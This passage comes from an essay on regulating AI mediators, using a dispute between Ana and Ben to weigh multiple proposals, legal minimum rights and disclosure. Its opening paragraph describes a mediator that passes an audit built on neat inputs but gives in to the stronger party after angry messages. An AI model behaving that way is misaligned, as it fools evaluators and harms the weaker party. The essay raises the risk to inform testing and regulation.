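A tester would have to run the deployed product on the kind of messages real users write. Razeghi points out that an audit can miss failures if it uses answers that differ from those the system gives in practice. A mediator might pass when given a neat summary of the facts and then give in to Ben after ten angry messages.

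### Proposals from several baselines

A mediator could show Ana and Ben all three proposals and the reasoning behind each, instead of choosing one baseline. This makes it harder to present any of them as the objective answer. Ana might learn that she has a claim she hadn't thought of, and Ben would have to explain why he should profit from equipment that isn't his.

But they would still have to choose, and Ben could insist on 70. The designer would also influence them by deciding which proposals to include. If people tend to settle near the average of the proposals they see, proposals of 30, 50 and 55 for Ana would lead to a settlement near 45. Leaving out the rights-corrected proposal of 55 would lower this to about 40. Showing several proposals is therefore better for informing people than for protecting them from a stronger party.

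### Minimum rights

The law could also fix certain rights and leave everything else to the parties. For example, a legislature could forbid AI mediators from crediting anyone with property they are wrongly keeping, and let the parties decide how to share the surplus. This needs less agreement than a full theory of fairness, because people who disagree about whether Ben should benefit from his own customers can still agree that he shouldn't benefit from Ana's equipment.

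The rule's wording would make a large difference to Ana. If the rule applies to the starting point, an equal-gains split gives her 55. If it only requires that the final deal be worth at least as much to her as her rights, she must get at least 25, so a deal that gives her 30 and Ben 70 passes. Ben would prefer the second version, and so might a developer who wanted a high rate of agreement.

A fixed minimum can also prevent a deal. If Ben's fallback were 80, he would leave Ana at most 20, which is less than the 25 she could earn with her own equipment. A mediator that obeyed the rule would have to stop and send her to a court or a lawyer. That is good advice if she can recover the equipment cheaply, but otherwise she gets nothing when she could have had up to 20. A rule could let her accept less after someone independent has explained her rights, although Ben would then press her to accept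 less.

Disclosure and a legal minimum work better together. The minimum would stop Ben from shopping for a mediator that ignored Ana's ownership, and published tests would show whether mediators complied. Beyond that minimum, a panel or a developer could set the default for sharing the surplus, and Ana and Ben could change it if both agreed. Ben could still refuse to mediate unless Ana accepted a change, or bargain with her directly. Ana's best protection against this pressure would be a cheap way to get her equipment back.
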